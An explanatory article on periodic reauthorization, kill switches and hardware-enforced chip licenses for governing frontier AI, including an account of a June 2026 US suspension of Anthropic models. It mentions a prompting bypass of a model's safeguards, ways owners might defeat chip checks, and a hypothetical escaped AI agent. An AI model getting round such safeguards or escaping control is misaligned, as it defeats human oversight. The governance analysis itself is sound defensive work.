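# Periodic reauthorization as a governance tool for frontier AI capabilities

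## What is periodic reauthorization?

Under periodic reauthorization, permission to use something expires on a set date or after a set amount of use unless an authority renews it. Driving licenses and security passes commonly work this way. Researchers have proposed the same treatment for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models and the specialized chips that run them, so that a government or a developer could take a dangerous capability out of use by not renewing permission. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, points out that if chips needed a fresh digital license to keep running, regulators could halt them after a dangerous capability came to light by issuing no new licenses.

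A permission expires if nobody renews it. Revocation withdraws a permission before it expires, which requires somebody to decide, send word, and make sure the word reaches whoever checks the permission. A scheme can use both. Expiry alone is slow, since even after the authority has decided to refuse the next permission, the holder can carry on until the current one runs out, a delay known as the exposure window. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a design study for AI chips, gives the example of a three-month license, which would let an owner ignore a change of rules for up to three months. Designers also have to decide whether the system stops (fails closed) or carries on (fails open) when the check itself breaks down, for example during a network outage.

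An emergency shutdown order is an instruction to halt a running system at once, whatever permission its operator holds. Much of the public debate in 2026 concerned such orders, under the name "kill switch". *AI Kill Switches*, a November 2026 paper by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sorts the possible actions by level, from the hardware and physical infrastructure up to the software and communications through which an AI system acts. The owner of each level has the technical means to carry out the order, but may not be the company that built the model. Actions within a level range from narrow to broad, and broader ones do more collateral damage. A network operator can block one address or cut the connections among many, and an infrastructure operator can disconnect one chip or a whole data center. Blocking a malicious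 customer's access may be enough against misuse of a commercial model, while an agent that has escaped unnoticed may require several broad measures and a good deal of coordination.

All of this assumes that officials know where the incident comes from, which mechanism would stop it with the least disruption, and whom to call. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) examined one such mechanism, cutting the electricity, and concluded that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could do it both quickly and legally. Officials might struggle to locate the hardware, and on-site backup power could keep it running, as it did at data centers that lost their grid connection in two recent events. If the firms involved did not act voluntarily, officials would realistically have to go to court to force a shutdown.

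| Way of ending use | What the authority does | What happens if no message gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry | Declines to renew | Use stops when the current permission runs out |
| Revocation | Withdraws the permission early | Use continues until the permission expires, if it has an end date |
| Emergency shutdown order | Orders or carries out an immediate halt | Use continues |

### What can expire

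A legal license is permission that a government grants under a statute or rule. An analysis in Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, includes the option of a single license that a developer must obtain before starting work on a frontier model and can keep only by meeting requirements throughout training and deployment. Once such a license lapses, further use is unlawful. The machines still work, however, so inspectors and courts have to enforce the lapse.

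Reauthorization could also be enforced physically, through chips. A chip license is a small, digitally signed file that a chip needs in order to work. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, compare these files to temporary passwords. Each file unlocks a specified amount of computation, after which the chip shuts down or runs at reduced capacity until its operator obtains another. They point out that the file is unrelated to an export license or other government approval, although a government could well make one a condition of the other. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, an April 2026 survey of such mechanisms, classifies enforcement built into hardware as largely theoretical.

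In principle, access to a model's weights can also expire. A modern AI model is a network of simple processing units, and a weight is a number that sets the strength of one connection between them. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the model's mistakes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the first stage of training uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Running the finished model, called inference, uses the trained weights and takes far less computation per request. Copying the weights is also inexpensive, so anyone with a readable copy and suitable chips can run the model without repeating the training.

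Access to weights can lapse only if using them requires something besides the file, such as a key. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) describes a model that gives its full accuracy only to someone who presents the current access key. The key is a small, influential part of the weights, so a leaked copy of the rest is of limited use. This restricts access but does not yet make it expire. For that, the developer would have to change the key from time to time and be able to refuse the new one, and the old key would have to stop working.

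Whether a government or developer withholds a chip license or a model key affects who is harmed. Withholding a chip license stops everything on that chip, including weather simulations and models nobody worries about, while withholding a model key stops one model wherever it needs that key and leaves the hardware free to run another.

### Hosted, installed and downloadable models

How fully a developer can withdraw a model depends on who holds the weights. Users of a hosted model send requests through a chat application or a programming interface (API), while the weights stay on servers that the developer or its cloud partners run. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) explains that the operator of a hosted model can monitor, throttle or revoke access, and can patch or retire the model.

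A customer-installed model runs on equipment that the customer controls, in its own building or in a private cloud. Businesses have ordinary reasons for wanting this. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a study of the costs and benefits of releasing weights, lists data location requirements, response time, customization and the risk of vendor changes among the factors companies weigh when choosing between hosted and on-premises deployment. The developer may still have a contract and a technical lock, but it doesn't control the equipment.

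Anybody can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as DeepSeek's R1. Websites that distribute models can take a file down, which deters casual users. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that nobody can recall copies that people have already stored or posted elsewhere. Users can also modify the model and share the result.

### The cryptography behind a renewal

Technical schemes for renewal rely on a few standard tools, most of which already protect ordinary computers. The most basic is a pair of linked keys, which are very large numbers that a computer generates together. The authority keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to everyone. To sign a message *m*, the authority computes a signature *s* = Sign(private key, *m*) and sends it with the message. The recipient computes Verify(public key, *m*, *s*), which returns "yes" only if the matching private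 key signed exactly that message, so altering a single digit makes the check fail. A chip can therefore use the public key to test whether a renewal is genuine, without holding any secret that its owner could use to forge one. The scheme's security depends on how hard it is to work out the private key from the public key. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, lists flaws in cryptographic algorithms among the threats and recommends using several different algorithms at once.

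A valid signature does not show that a message is new, so without a further safeguard, a holder could reuse last month's approval. The remedy is a nonce, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines as "a time-varying value that has at most a negligible chance of repeating". The device generates a fresh nonce, the authority includes it in the message it signs, and the device accepts only an answer containing that nonce. For a random 128-bit nonce, Petrie puts the probability of matching any earlier approval at around one in 10<sup>25</sup>, even after trillions of approvals. A device with secure memory can instead use a counter that only goes up.

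Secure boot protects the program that does the checking. When a device starts, it verifies the signature on its firmware, the basic software that controls the hardware, and runs only versions the manufacturer signed. An old version with a known flaw would also have a valid signature, so manufacturers add rollback protection, a record of the oldest version the device may load.

A remote authority will want evidence that all this is in place. Attestation provides that evidence. The device uses its own private key to sign a statement of its identity and the software it is running. The manufacturer keeps a list of the corresponding public keys, so outsiders can check the signature. Confidential computing keeps data and programs encrypted or isolated, even from the machine's owner. Together, the two would let a developer send encrypted weights to a customer's hardware and release the decryption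 key only after the hardware had shown that the required safeguards were running.

### Why expiry instead of a stop command

Refusing to renew a time-limited license is "the only reliable way" to build a remote off-switch, according to a footnote in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), which proposes security hardware that could verify how AI chips are used and enforce rules on them. The owner of a device ultimately controls what information reaches it, and so can block a signal telling it to stop. Petrie argues that, in practice, nobody can dependably send an "off" signal to chips that sit in an unknown place, behind physical shielding, with no internet connection.

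An uncooperative owner can block a stop command by unplugging a cable, because a device that receives no message keeps running. Under expiry, a device that receives no message stops, so disconnecting it does not help the owner. Keeping it running takes a valid renewal message, which can only be produced with the authority's private key. Renewal does not need a live connection, because a person can carry the signed file to an isolated data center on a storage device.

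Periodic reauthorization can also require owners to install rule updates. If regulators merely publish an update, owners who dislike it can leave it uninstalled. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a system in which each license specifies the oldest version of the rules under which the device may operate, so owners must install the update before their next license will work.

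The argument is strongest for hardware held by someone who may resist, and much weaker where the developer runs the servers. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, a *Scientific American* article of September 2026, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, told Hall that a local cutoff is probably technically trivial, but that a worldwide one would be almost impossible. Vermeer also doubted that companies would use such a switch, because shutting down would hurt them competitively and operationally. Expiry helps a little with that reluctance, because someone must then sign for continued use. But the scheme restrains nobody if an official under commercial pressure routinely approves every renewal.

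Stopping by default also has risks. A renewal might fail to arrive because of an accident or a dispute, as well as because someone decided to withhold it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that if several governments had to approve each renewal and could not agree, every device would lock down. As a possible remedy, it suggests letting some fraction of the approvers extend the existing permission. Whoever can withhold renewals also gains great power over the people who depend on them. Petrie and colleagues suggest reducing this power with a "baseline ruleset", a set of small or known-safe computations that a device would always perform, even without a license. They concede that a loophole in the baseline would be hard to close later, because owners could not be forced to update it.

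### Conditions for expiry to work

Periodic reauthorization requires that the capability be unusable without current permission. An expiry date in a contract does not ensure this, because anyone with a readable copy of a model's weights can still run the model after the license lapses. Engineers have to tie the permission to something the capability needs, such as the chip's basic operations or a key that decrypts the weights. A developer that hosts the model can enforce the permission without special hardware, since every request already passes through its servers.

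The holder must also be unable to skip the check, which is an unusual requirement. O'Gara and colleagues observe that much of the past work on chip security aimed to protect users' data from outsiders, whereas here the users themselves may be the attackers, with the equipment in their own building and plenty of time. An unforgeable signature is little help if the owner can alter the part of the device that checks it. Secure boot and tamper-resistant enclosures address this problem, with varying success.

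Even a perfect lock achieves little if a comparable capability is available elsewhere. Petrie and colleagues accept that motivated actors will always find some chips without the required hardware, and they expect their proposal to govern only the systems that need the most computation. The stock of chips without such controls grows with every year of production. Models pose the same difficulty. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones. On that estimate, refusing to renew access to a leading model might deny a determined user its abilities for some months, until someone released an open-weight model that could do the same work.

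## Can access to a hosted model be withdrawn?

Withdrawing access to a hosted model is technically simple. Each request includes a login or an API key, a secret code that identifies the customer's account. The developer's servers check it before passing the request to the model, so once the developer suspends an account, its next request fails. To withdraw a whole model, the developer can stop running it or send its requests to another one.

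Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude models, withdrew access on very different scales in June 2026. It removed one customer, a South Korean telephone company, from a restricted program. Days later it disabled its two newest models for everyone but left its older ones running. When it restored the public model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it added a filter that blocks one narrow kind of cybersecurity request and passes it to an older model.

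A developer has less direct control over access when other companies help run the servers. Customers can reach the current version, described in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, through Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry, and Google manages some deployments on its own cloud. In such cases, the developer may need its partner to cut off access. After the June shutdown, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to check whether any provider was still routing requests to the suspended models.

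### The June 2026 suspension

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company offered it only to selected organizations, for defensive work. On June 9 it released a newer model to a small number of trusted partners as Mythos 5 and, with much stronger safeguards, to the general public as Fable 5.

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, soon found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got around some of those safeguards, and told Anthropic. According to *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on June 11 during a call with White House officials about an unrelated matter, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The next day officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or take the model off the market.

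On June 12, Anthropic received an export control directive from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive barred every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from two of the company's models. Within hours, Anthropic disabled both models for all customers. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) called the practical effect "a global kill switch".

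The directive was an "is informed" letter, which the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses to tell a single company privately that it now needs a license for a particular export. These letters take effect immediately, without public consultation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed this one and cited two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation that lets BIS require a license when an item might end up with certain countries' military intelligence services.

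The order covered foreigners inside the United States through the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in the country as exporting it to that person's home country. Anthropic could apply for licenses. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company failed to comply, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

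The order would stay in force until BIS revised or rescinded it, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic had needed no license to launch the models, so officials had to step in to stop them, and the ban then continued by default. Under periodic reauthorization, Anthropic's permission to offer the models would have expired on a set date unless it was renewed.

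Lawyers questioned whether the department had the power it used. A customer who sends Fable 5 a question receives an answer but never sees the weights or the source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat that exchange as a release of the model's technology. Mayer Brown pointed to three BIS advisory opinions, issued between 2009 and 2014, that companies had relied on to treat remote use of cloud software as outside the export rules. Rozenshtein found the legal basis at least plausible. The regulations define technology broadly enough that they might cover some of a model's answers, such as help with a cyberattack, though that would not obviously justify blocking all use by foreigners. When one of Anthropic's customers sued on June 23, the models had already been offline for eleven days, because Anthropic had obeyed before any court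 could consider the question.

### The disputed reasons

Lutnick's stated reason was the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Anthropic objected that the letter gave no specific details. Officials gave the press other reasons. One told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, and that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defenses (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) relays a report that the government suspected a China-linked group had already used the bypass. The basis for that suspicion is unclear, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with it.

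Much depended on how serious the bypass was. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said it made a cyber weapon operable, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the bypass narrow. The company later tested other models on the flaws listed in Amazon's report and found that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could also identify them. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code showing how to exploit one flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same.

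Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. The government's case is harder to assess. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, as S&P Global (2026) reported. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), elsewhere in the department. Yet by Anthropic's account, CAISI's researchers tested both the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic is right about the other models, the shutdown denied attackers very little of what the reported bypass offered.

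Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but it objected to the way this was done and wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It also warned that applying the same standard to every company would halt nearly all new releases, because no developer can yet make a model fully resistant to such bypasses. Officials replied that they had spent hours asking for cooperation and had used export controls as a last resort. Kessler confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the letter before it went out, and said that the law did not require them to.

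### Why an order about foreigners stopped everyone

The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic said it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Users open an account with an email address and a form that does not ask for nationality, according to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*. Location is a poor substitute because users can disguise it, and even an accurate location would not distinguish a foreign engineer from an American in the same San Francisco office.

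Many requests come from sources other than a person typing into a chat window. Greenberg Traurig pointed to internal company tools, sales platforms and AI agents working on their own. One API key may serve thousands of a customer's employees, and the developer may know only which company holds it.

A developer can withdraw access from some users and not others only if its records already distinguish between them. It can immediately cut off an account, a company or a model, but to cut off users of a particular nationality, it must already have collected and checked users' nationalities. For a service with hundreds of millions of users, that would mean something like a passport check for each of them, and business customers would have to confirm the nationality of everyone who used their tools.

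Lutnick first eased the ban on June 26, when he exempted Mythos 5 for the organizations on an attached list and their foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic now had to check only whether an organization was on the list. More than 100 US institutions could use the model again, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The exemption also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. Rozenshtein had warned that banning them might exclude some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguards.

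Cutting off access so widely raised political concerns abroad. Nolan reported that the British member of parliament Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5. Nolan also reported that the French presidential candidate Bruno Retailleau called the episode a "wake-up call" about depending on other countries' technology. If foreign customers respond by moving to models they can run themselves, the next withdrawal will affect fewer of them.

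### The terms of the return

Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 worldwide on July 1, with the cloud platforms to follow. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, and reported that it blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The tradeoff was more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging.

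Anthropic also promised to give government evaluators earlier access to its most capable future models and their safeguards, notify officials of significant bypasses, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*, presented such commitments as given in exchange for lifting the controls. According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026), it was not clear at the time which assurances had persuaded officials. Lutnick simply announced that the models no longer needed a license, so Anthropic could again offer them with no renewal date, as it could on June 9.

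### Vetted access

In a vetted-access program, a developer admits organizations by name and gives them capabilities it withholds from the public. Anthropic's program, Project Glasswing, supplies Mythos models to organizations that use them to find software flaws before attackers do. The program added roughly 150 members in early June, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*. One was SK Telecom, South Korea's largest wireless carrier. The White House soon asked Anthropic to remove SK Telecom over alleged ties to China, which the carrier denies, and Anthropic did so immediately. Because the request concerned a single organization, Anthropic could comply without affecting anyone else's access.

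At the government's request, OpenAI first opened its GPT-5.6 model on June 26 only to a small group of vetted partners whose names it had shared with officials. In July the administration cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that this process amounted to licensing without a statute.

It is less clear whether partners in these programs ever have to renew their access. Anthropic's June announcements explain Glasswing's purpose without giving a term for membership, and OpenAI's launch announcement described a limited preview before a wider release. The agreements with individual partners may be more specific. In the June 26 letter, Lutnick reserved the right to reassess the license requirements "should circumstances change" and to alter the list of approved organizations at any time. This lets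 officials revoke access but does not require them to review the list by a given date, so an organization keeps its access unless they act to remove it.

A fixed term would be easy to add, because the developer already has a list of members and a server that checks them. At each renewal, the developer could check whether a partner had changed owners or no longer needed the model. But renewal would probably have made no difference in the case of SK Telecom, whose alleged ties to China troubled officials almost as soon as it joined. Tom's Hardware traced the concern to the long-standing Chinese interests of SK Telecom's parent group, which a check at admission could have found.

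### What withdrawal cannot reach

Switching off a model does not recover what its users have already obtained. Anyone who used Fable 5 between June 9 and June 12 kept the code it had written and the details of any software flaws it had found. The R Street Institute observed that the order also did not stop an American from passing the model's answers to a foreigner. Another developer may have used the answers to train its own model, a practice called distillation. Closing that developer's account would cut off new answers, but the model it had already trained would keep working.

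Stolen weights would be a more serious loss. A thief with a readable copy could run the model without sending requests to Anthropic, so there would be no account to suspend. The thief would also avoid the classifiers, which are separate systems that Anthropic runs alongside the model.

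## How would a chip that needs renewed licenses work?

A thief who has stolen a model's weights still needs suitable chips to run them. In January 2024, two American research organizations proposed chips that would need renewed permission to keep working. Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers set out one version in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They wanted every high-performance data center AI chip to contain a security module, a protected component that would let the chip run only with up-to-date firmware and, where the rules required one, a current "operating license". The manufacturer or a regulator would renew the license key periodically.

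The proposal's immediate purpose was to enforce U.S. export controls on advanced AI chips. Smugglers were already getting around the restrictions on sales to China. Under the proposal, the government could withhold a chip's next license if the owner had obtained the chip illegally or a user refused a legally required check. CNAS pointed out that everyday products already contain much of the necessary technology. An iPhone's hardware blocks unauthorized applications, for example, and Google remotely checks the chips in its data centers for signs of compromise.

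Ten days later RAND, a US research organization, published a working paper by Gabriel Kulp and six colleagues. Its subtitle gives its aim as finding technical ways to exempt certain chips from export controls. A chip with built-in limits might be safe to sell where an ordinary one was not. The paper discusses two such limits, according to Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, which reproduces RAND's summary. Offline licensing requires the chip to have fresh license files but no live internet connection, and a "fixed set" restricts which chips can work together as a cluster.

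O'Gara and colleagues explain that RAND's version of offline licensing needs a meter that counts the chip's work and a throttle that enforces the limit, in addition to the license itself. The designer can choose what to count. A limit on data sent between chips would mainly affect jobs spread over many chips, such as training a large model, while each chip could still work alone. Clock cycles or electricity use measure only how long or how hard a chip has run.

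In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) soon made offline licensing one part of a larger proposal, the "Compute Pause Button", a plan for governments to prevent any training run worldwide that exceeds an agreed amount of computation.

### A lock in the firmware

The CNAS and RAND reports left most of the engineering unspecified. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) details the simplest version, which a manufacturer could deliver to existing chips as a firmware update.

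To obtain licenses, an owner sends the regulator the identification numbers of its chips, by email or through a website. The regulator can also ask who owns the chips, where they are and what they are for. If the regulator approves the request, it signs one or more licenses for each chip. The manufacturer could distribute the licenses from servers it already runs, but Petrie would not give it a role in approving them, because a company that refuses its own customers risks bad publicity.

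The chip checks each part of the license before accepting it.

| Part of the license | What the chip checks | What the check prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Chip identity | It matches the chip's own number | Use of one license on thousands of chips |
| License number | It is higher than that of any license the chip has used | Reuse of an old license |
| Allowance, in clock cycles | It is a reasonable number, and not negative, for example | A faulty entry upsetting the meter |
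| Signature | It fits the contents and the regulator's public key, which is stored in the firmware | Forged or altered licenses |

When the chip starts, secure boot confirms that the firmware is genuine. The firmware then searches the chip's memory for a valid, unused license. If it finds none, it reports an error, requests a license and does no computation. If it finds one, it records the license number as used, adds the license's allowance to a meter and lets the chip work normally. The meter falls with every clock cycle, the regular tick that paces a chip's circuits. When the meter reaches zero, the chip halts and the firmware searches for a license again. An owner can load several licenses in advance, so the chip moves from one to the next without interrupting a job.

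Petrie's example license allows 10<sup>15</sup> clock cycles. At 1.5 billion cycles a second, a realistic speed for an AI chip, it would last a little under eight days. Cycles pass whether the chip is working hard or hardly working, so the meter measures running time. Petrie considered this good enough for a scheme that only had to turn chips on or off. Every AI chip can count cycles, and many probably have several clocks, which the firmware could compare to detect tampering.

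The license runs down with use and has no expiry date, so a chip that is switched off for a year keeps its unused licenses. An owner who expected to be refused more licenses could therefore build up a reserve. To prevent this, Petrie suggests that regulators require attestation that a chip has used its earlier licenses before they issue more. Switching the chip off does forfeit the rest of the license in use, because preserving that balance would require memory that the chip could rewrite but the owner could not.

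The record of used licenses needs similar protection. Ordinary flash memory is unsuitable because an owner can usually overwrite it. Petrie proposes a counter made of tiny fuses, which the chip can blow but nobody can restore. A chip would have perhaps tens or hundreds of fuses to spare. If it had 100 and used one per license, each license would have to last about 18 days to cover a five-year working life, so a refusal to renew could take that long to have an effect. A chip without suitable memory could instead ask the regulator to sign a fresh nonce each time it started.

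An owner could escape licensing by reloading firmware from before it was introduced, so the update must also advance the chip's rollback counter, which the regulator can confirm through attestation. To protect the metering, several meters can count use in parallel, and the chip cancels the rest of the current license if their readings disagree.

According to Petrie, Nvidia's public documentation implies that its H100, a widely used AI chip, has the essential security features, although it is unclear how much protected memory is free. But governments would still have to compel owners to install the new firmware on existing chips, or make installation a condition of easier access to future chips. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) concludes that many deployed chips would escape such mechanisms for as long as they remained useful, because nobody can add them to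 a chip that doesn't already have certain firmware.

### Thousands of locks in the hardware

In the firmware design, a skilled attacker has only one check to defeat. In 2025 Petrie proposed spreading the check across the whole chip, in thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Each block performs a simple task the chip cannot work without, such as addition or routing. In Petrie's minimal example, a block reads the first digit of an address and sends the data left if it is 0 and right if it is 1.

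A block without current approval stops performing its task, and a fault in any part of the chip spoils the overall calculation. Petrie argues that this reverses the usual imbalance in computer security, where an attacker has to succeed only once. Here the attacker has to disable most of the blocks on a chip without damaging the working circuits beside them, and then repeat this on every other chip.

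Each block keeps its own allowance, which starts at zero whenever the chip powers on. To get more, the block generates a nonce, which the chip's owner forwards to whoever authorizes use. A license signed for that nonce raises the allowance by a set amount, and each operation the block performs lowers it by one. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops until another license arrives.

The firmware design lets the owner stockpile licenses for later restarts, but this one does not, because those licenses would have to match nonces that the block has not yet produced. The authorizer's public key is part of the circuit, so nobody can replace it by reprogramming the chip.

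All this takes little space. A compact circuit for checking signatures needs roughly 9,000 logic gates, the elementary switches from which engineers build digital circuits, and the random number generator needs fewer than 100. At four transistors per gate, Petrie puts the total at under 40,000 transistors per block. Ten thousand blocks would then use at most

10,000 × 40,000 = 400 million transistors,

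which is 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. Petrie takes this as the approximate share of the chip's area. The estimate leaves out the work of fitting thousands of blocks into a crowded layout, which Petrie acknowledges could complicate the physical design.

Issuing the licenses would be a larger operation than in the firmware scheme. In one of Petrie's calculations, a million chips have 1,000 blocks each and every block needs two licenses a day, which comes to two billion signatures a day, or about 23,000 a second. The nonces also add up to roughly 10 kilobytes of outgoing data, which might concern the operator of an isolated data center, who has to be sure that nothing else leaves with them.

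Petrie would mix several types of block in each chip to avoid relying on one algorithm. Some would build their nonces from a counter instead of a random number. The counter would need about 2,000 one-time fuses to support daily licenses for five years. Other blocks would use no cryptography and would instead share 10,000 secret bits with the authorizer. Each monthly license would have to supply the 50 bits that the nonce specified.

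### A processor that supervises the chip

Both of Petrie's designs turn a whole chip on or off. A more ambitious proposal, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, would require a license only for particular actions. The concept came from David Dalrymple of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government research funder. *flex HEGs memo* (2024) set two requirements. Nobody should be able to get around the check without permanently disabling the device, even by sophisticated physical tampering, and decision-makers should be able to change the rules without changing the hardware. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), an interim report, developed the idea, and a three-part study followed in 2025.

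In Dalrymple's original vision, chips would apply internationally agreed rules by themselves, and no authority would need to know who owned them or where they were. In a 2025 study, Petrie and colleagues judged this infeasible for early versions because it would require nearly flawless software and physical protection, which nobody could justifiably trust before the technology was widely used. Early devices would probably need occasional inspections, and inspectors would need a register of owners and locations. Owners would therefore lose some of the privacy that had made the original idea attractive.

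The proposed device puts the AI chip and its memory inside a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, general-purpose chip called the guarantee processor. All data and instructions entering or leaving the AI chip pass through this processor, which can inspect them and block operations that break the rules. If sensors in the enclosure detect tampering, the device erases its secrets, including the private key it uses for attestation. It could also blow many microscopic fuses to ruin the AI chip. The tamper response is separate from the guarantee processor so nobody can trigger it remotely. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* recommends that the enclosure and the processor also be independent of each other, partly because different parties may need to design and manufacture them.

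Suppose the rules require a license for any training run of more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the level at which a US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report a model. No single chip performs anything close to that number, so the guarantee processors have to keep a shared account:

1. Each processor counts the operations that its chip contributes to an intermediate result, such as a partly trained set of weights.
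2. It attaches a signed "receipt" with the count when it sends the result to another device.
3. The next processor adds its own chip's contribution. If three chips have contributed *X*, *Y* and *Z* operations, the receipt shows *X* + *Y* + *Z*.
4. Before an operation that would take the total past 10<sup>26</sup>, the processor looks for an unexpired license. If there is none, it blocks the operation.

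An authority might grant the license after auditing the developer, and decline to renew it if the developer later broke a regulation. Smaller jobs could still run on the same chips. Stricter rules could require the authority to sign each large run individually, or require a license for any use at all. Requiring a license for any use would make the device a remote off-switch, like Petrie's other designs.

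The accounting is harder than this example suggests. Processors have to avoid counting the same work twice, and Petrie and colleagues say that detecting computation that enters a run disguised as training data is an open problem. They describe their mechanisms as rough sketches and are not confident that all of them would be practical.

### Comparing the designs

| | Firmware licensing (2024) | Security blocks (2025) | Flexible guarantees (2025) |
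|---|---|---|---|
| What a license permits | A number of clock cycles on one chip | A number of operations by each block | Particular actions, such as very large training runs, or all use |
| Where the check happens | In the chip's existing firmware | In thousands of circuits across the chip | In a separate processor beside the chip |
| Use on chips already sold | Possible if they have the right security features and the owner installs the update | Impossible | Possible only in weaker, partial versions |
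| Assumption about physical security | Attacks cost too much to repeat on thousands of chips | Attackers cannot disable most blocks without ruining the chip | The enclosure detects tampering, even by a state, and responds in time |

Partial versions of flexible guarantees would reuse existing parts. A network card, which already handles the traffic in and out of a server, might serve as the guarantee processor for all the server's chips. Locks, seals and cameras could replace the enclosure. This setup would work much better for a data center that wanted to prove it was following the rules than for one whose owner meant to break them.

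The firmware design's assumption about physical attacks is reasonable for training, because a frontier training run needs so many chips that an attack requiring expensive equipment and careful work on each one would be of little use. The difficulty of repeating the attack thousands of times offers much less protection against someone with stolen model weights, who might need to unlock only a small number of chips.

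Petrie's security blocks are meant to resist stronger opponents, chiefly a secret billion-dollar project with expert engineers trying to unlock more than 10,000 chips. Resisting a government that attacks chips openly is harder, and Petrie treats it as an ambitious goal. Flexible guarantees would have to withstand governments from the start, because their main purpose is to let rival states verify each other's promises.

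Designers can spread the protection across the chip or concentrate it in one processor. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* observes that scattered security blocks are harder to defeat because there are many of them, but they have no common barrier around them. A single guarantee processor is easier to enclose, but an attacker who defeats it has defeated the whole system. No one has published how much passing all the chip's traffic through a supervising processor would slow the chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) names the secure processor and the tamper-proof enclosure as the likely main difficulties.

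A cheaper option than any of the three is for the manufacturer to add limits to counters the chip already has. The H100, for example, counts its own arithmetic operations, memory accesses and data transfers. But engineers built these counters for debugging, and firmware can access them, so *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates this the weakest approach against a hostile owner. It suggests adapted counters for domestic regulation in the near term, where data center companies cooperate, and enclosed processors where more is at stake. It also recommends the standard that international nuclear inspectors apply, under which tampering has to leave evidence that an inspection would find, over a demand for perfect tamper-proofing.

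### What a chip license cannot detect

In all of these designs, the license controls computation. None can detect a dangerous capability, which depends on what a trained model can do and how people use its answers. In an example from Petrie and colleagues, a model searches a computer system for security flaws, and the chips perform the same calculations whether the user intends to repair the flaws or exploit them.

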